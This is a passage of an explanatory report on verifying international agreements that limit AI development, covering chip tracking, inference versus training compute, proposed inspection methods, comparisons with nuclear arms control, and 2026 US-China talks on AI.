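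| Needed to do the harm | Yes for training, but a few chips can run a finished model | Yes |
| Countable without exposing secrets | Yes | Yes, but the count doesn't show what the chip is doing |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, and a small site is easy to miss, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Chips are easier to track than warheads because commercial manufacturers sell most AI chips and keep records of how many they made, whereas governments make warheads in their own secret plants.

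### One chip, several uses

Inference means running a trained model. A company can use the same chips to:

- train a new model
- answer customers' questions
- run thousands of copies of a model as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision
- produce text on which to train the next model

A count of chips doesn't show how they are used, just as a count of Iskander launchers doesn't show how many have nuclear warheads. This matters partly because extra computing after training can improve a model's results considerably.

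DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, measured how much extra computing at inference improved the results of R1-Zero, a model it described in January 2025. The model solved 71 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition when it answered each one once. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score rose to 86.7 per cent. The weights were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from using about 64 times as much computing on each problem. The 2026 International AI Safety Report attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after initial training, including giving a model more computing to work through a problem.

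Inference is also part of training. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model, and they became much better at reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs a model on many problems, scores its answers and adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, so from outside, a large part of this training looks like serving customers.

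A treaty that limits only training compute would miss part of what makes models capable. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that agreements might eventually have to cover inference too. But data centre owners have ordinary commercial reasons to run models day and night, so heavy inference is not evidence of a violation.

### What a hidden stock of chips could do

Suppose a country keeps 20,000 chips off its declaration. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the country gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Over 90 days, the chips would perform

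20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about three times Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 60 times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. Better algorithms since 2023 would make the resulting model considerably stronger than GPT-4.

At $30,000 each, the 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, which a government could afford. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 20,000 would be 1 to 1.3 per cent of one year's output of one product. Inspectors would need to account for nearly every chip to rule out a stock of this size, much as they would need very precise plutonium records to rule out a few hundred hidden warheads.

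The country could also use the chips for inference. If one copy of a model needed 16 chips and could work on 40 tasks at once, 20,000 chips would run 50,000 agents. The country wouldn't have to train a model, because it could use a declared one that someone had copied onto a drive.

Instead of hiding chips in a secret building, a company could divert computing from a data centre it has declared. Suppose the data centre has 100,000 chips, and inspectors can measure its computing only to within 5 per cent. The company could divert the equivalent of 5,000 chips without exceeding the margin of error. Over a year, that would give it about as much computing as the 20,000 hidden chips would provide in 90 days.

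### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to verify:

1. The company used its chips as it declared.
2. The declared uses comply with the rules.
3. The company did nothing else of significance on the declared chips.
4. There are no large undeclared stocks of chips.

A cheater would violate the claim that inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation of each of the first three claims but only a 20 per cent chance for the last, their chance of catching the cheater would be about 20 per cent.

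The researchers then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims by itself.

| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code and data that a chip runs, which it records and signs | Attackers may be able to break the features | Versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
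| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Full coverage requires redesigned hardware, and encryption can block it | Needs development |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Inspectors have to infer the computing from indirect signs | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | A small, loyal team may stay silent | Could start soon |
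| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and informants | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

The chips' own security features would give the most detailed view, but they have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Neither China nor the United States has much reason to trust a monitoring feature designed in the other country. If inspectors found an unfixable flaw in four million H100s, replacing them would cost about $120 billion.

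Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because the two countries could design them together and add them to existing chips. But a treaty might need one device per chip, or millions in total, to keep the margin of error small. Both sides would also have to check that nobody had built spying equipment into them, as with the information barriers for warheads.

### Rechecking a declared workload

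Inspectors can test a declaration by rerunning part of the computing, but no government would give a rival its model weights to do this. Baker and colleagues therefore propose rerunning it on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help to guard. For a training run, the check would work roughly like this.

1. **The company makes a declaration.** It records the training data, the code, the final weights and versions of the model saved along the way.
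2. **The inspectors provide the computers.** They supply and operate the trusted cluster, so they know it isn't faking the results.
3. **The company controls what leaves.** Its guards block outside connections and search people on the way out. Only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", can leave the room.
4. **The inspectors repeat random segments.** They start from one saved version, rerun the declared training steps and check that they get nearly the same next version.
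5. **They look for forged records.** A company might be able to construct a history that passes the rerun without having done the declared training, so the inspectors need further tests of the data and code.
6. **They test the model.** They can check, for example, whether it exceeds an agreed score on a test of dangerous abilities.
7. **They add up the computing.** They estimate how much the data centre could have done from its power use and other readings, then subtract the declared work. A large remainder suggests an undeclared project.

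The inspectors don't have to repeat the whole run, because random checks work here as they do for a list of warheads. For inference, they would regenerate a sample of the model's answers, so the company would have to store its customers' prompts or some protected record of them.

The last step is the least developed. The owner could make declared work look more demanding than it is, for example by running it inefficiently, and use the spare computing capacity for something else. To detect this, inspectors would have to know how fast the work should run on those chips and how much power it should take. Baker and colleagues list modelling this among the unsolved problems.

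They conclude that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, any of whom might report a violation, though automation could shrink that number. The UK AI Security Institute tested the technical side in a small pilot with Anthropic, an American AI company, using secure hardware to run a safety test while keeping sensitive information confidential. Both sides cooperated, so the pilot shows little about how the equipment would withstand a hostile government.

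The scheme also deliberately leaves out small-scale use. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, partly to avoid monitoring ordinary computers. They acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when few people run it. Interviews and power sensors would work poorly against such a project, because it would need few staff and its power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

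### Limiting the connections between chips

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to allow inference while making large-scale training impractical. Thousands of chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas a chip answering a question only has to send out a little text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but slow each group's connection to everything else.

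A group of chips producing 100,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each would send 0.4 megabytes a second, well within a limit of 1 megabyte a second. At that limit, sending one full update to a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days. A training run needs many thousands of updates, so groups that exchanged full updates at every step could not train a model together.

Inspectors could enforce this without seeing any code, which is its main appeal. It would also slow anyone trying to send the weights out over the network. But developers are getting better at training with fewer and smaller exchanges of data, and a group of 128 chips can still train by itself. At the speed assumed for the hidden stock, such a group would reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months.

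The limit doesn't stop a group from producing training data either. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were 5,000 tokens long, the connection could transmit the whole set in about 11 hours. An agreement that relied on bandwidth limits would therefore restrict large training runs much more than other ways of improving a model.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss ways to check where chips are. Inspectors could count them and install cameras, and this could start at once if governments allowed access. Alternatively, each chip could prove its approximate location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world, since signals take longer to travel farther. This would reveal less about a site than inspections, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it seem to be somewhere else. They judge most of the methods they reviewed to be years from use. One exception is a secure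 processor that engineers could attach to existing chips, which they think might take less than two years to design and test.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

The MIRI draft treaty would go further and bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues would have governments find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence and inspections, then track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls that could later reduce the need for visits.

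Inspectors at these sites would first have to tell whether chips were running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it mixes the two.

The 16-chip limit would restrict training fairly well. At the same speed as before, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft bans training. But they would pass 10²², the level at which training needs approval, in about 18 days, so small illegal runs would still be possible. Ten groups of 16 chips working together efficiently could reach 10²⁴ in six months.

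The draft would do much less to restrict inference. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for one of the best openly released models. The draft accepts this because it aims to stop more powerful models from being developed, not to take existing ones out of use. But if someone secretly trained a dangerous model and copied it before inspectors arrived, a legal number of chips could run it.

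The plan would also be very intrusive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, that companies and investors would bear large costs, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. A government would probably accept the plan only if it were as worried about superintelligence as Scher and colleagues are.

### The comparison with nuclear verification

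In 2023 Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that countries managed in nuclear arms control. He considered three:

- **Secrecy.** Companies would fear spying, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.
- **Cost.** He estimated that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as inspecting civilian nuclear sites, or less.
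- **Lack of precedent.** The best nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, so governments could begin with a limited AI system and expand it.

The argument depends mainly on engineers developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up an initial system before they urgently need a strong one. It also covers only the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips with built-in monitoring features. In a 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues are less hopeful about those features and warn that, without a major effort, the features will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair.

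The nuclear monitoring systems that Baker reviewed covered launchers, missiles, declared nuclear material and test explosions, but never counted stored warheads. Their success is therefore good evidence that countries could count large data centres and limit the biggest training runs, but weak evidence that they could control how many copies of a model exist or how a given chip is used.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that chips are more like plutonium than like warheads. Hatz finds several proposals that borrow from controls on nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency already tracks plutonium and enriched uranium in countries that use them for electricity, so inspectors can account for a material that also has civilian uses. Chips and nuclear material both come from a few complex plants, and each is needed to make the dangerous product.

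This reply is persuasive about finding chips, and chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but a hidden chip will be outdated within several years, so a cheater would have to keep obtaining new ones.

It is less persuasive about what people do with chips. To use civilian plutonium in a bomb, a country has to remove it from a reactor site, which leaves a gap in the accounts. A company can switch a chip from a permitted task to a forbidden one and back without moving it, so an inspector who counted the chips would find none missing.

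The number of chips needed also falls as algorithms improve, so a stock too small to matter when governments sign a treaty may become large enough later. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, and that figure stays the same.

Even the nuclear inspection system has had serious gaps. According to Baker, earlier inspections repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though the countries involved either abandoned their weapons programmes or were found out by others before they had a bomb. Iraq came close despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system afterwards. Governments could also strengthen an AI treaty after a failure, but only if they could recover from it.

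Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that INF Treaty inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They point out that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will behave dangerously. A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting only computing, but computing is a proxy whose connection to the danger keeps changing.

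They also note that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest that, for now, countries may do better with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI, than with limits.

Hatz's review also raises a political problem. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear materials and plants under international control. One study she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could see a freeze on chips the same way while American companies are ahead. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because we can also learn from nuclear policies that wouldn't work for AI.

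### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the next meeting would take place by November.

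According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel. None of these aims involves limiting chips, training or models.

The day after the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should start without a human. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security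 risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The commitment is also vague. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. It notes that Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the new understanding would work in practice. The commitment would be even harder to verify than a limit on computing, because an officer's approval leaves nothing for a satellite or a chip inspector to see.

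The United States is restricting China's computing power without an agreement. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, but that China had ordered few of them because it was building its own chip industry. Members of Congress are also promoting bills to track exported chips, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026).

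These measures could help or hinder a later treaty. A system for tracking American chips would provide some of the records that Baker and colleagues want. They suggest that checking how exported chips are used could one day replace broad bans. But the restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to hide the chips they obtain. If China comes to rely on chips it makes itself, American records of Nvidia's sales will cover less and less of China's computing power, and a treaty would need inspectors in Chinese chip plants as well. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
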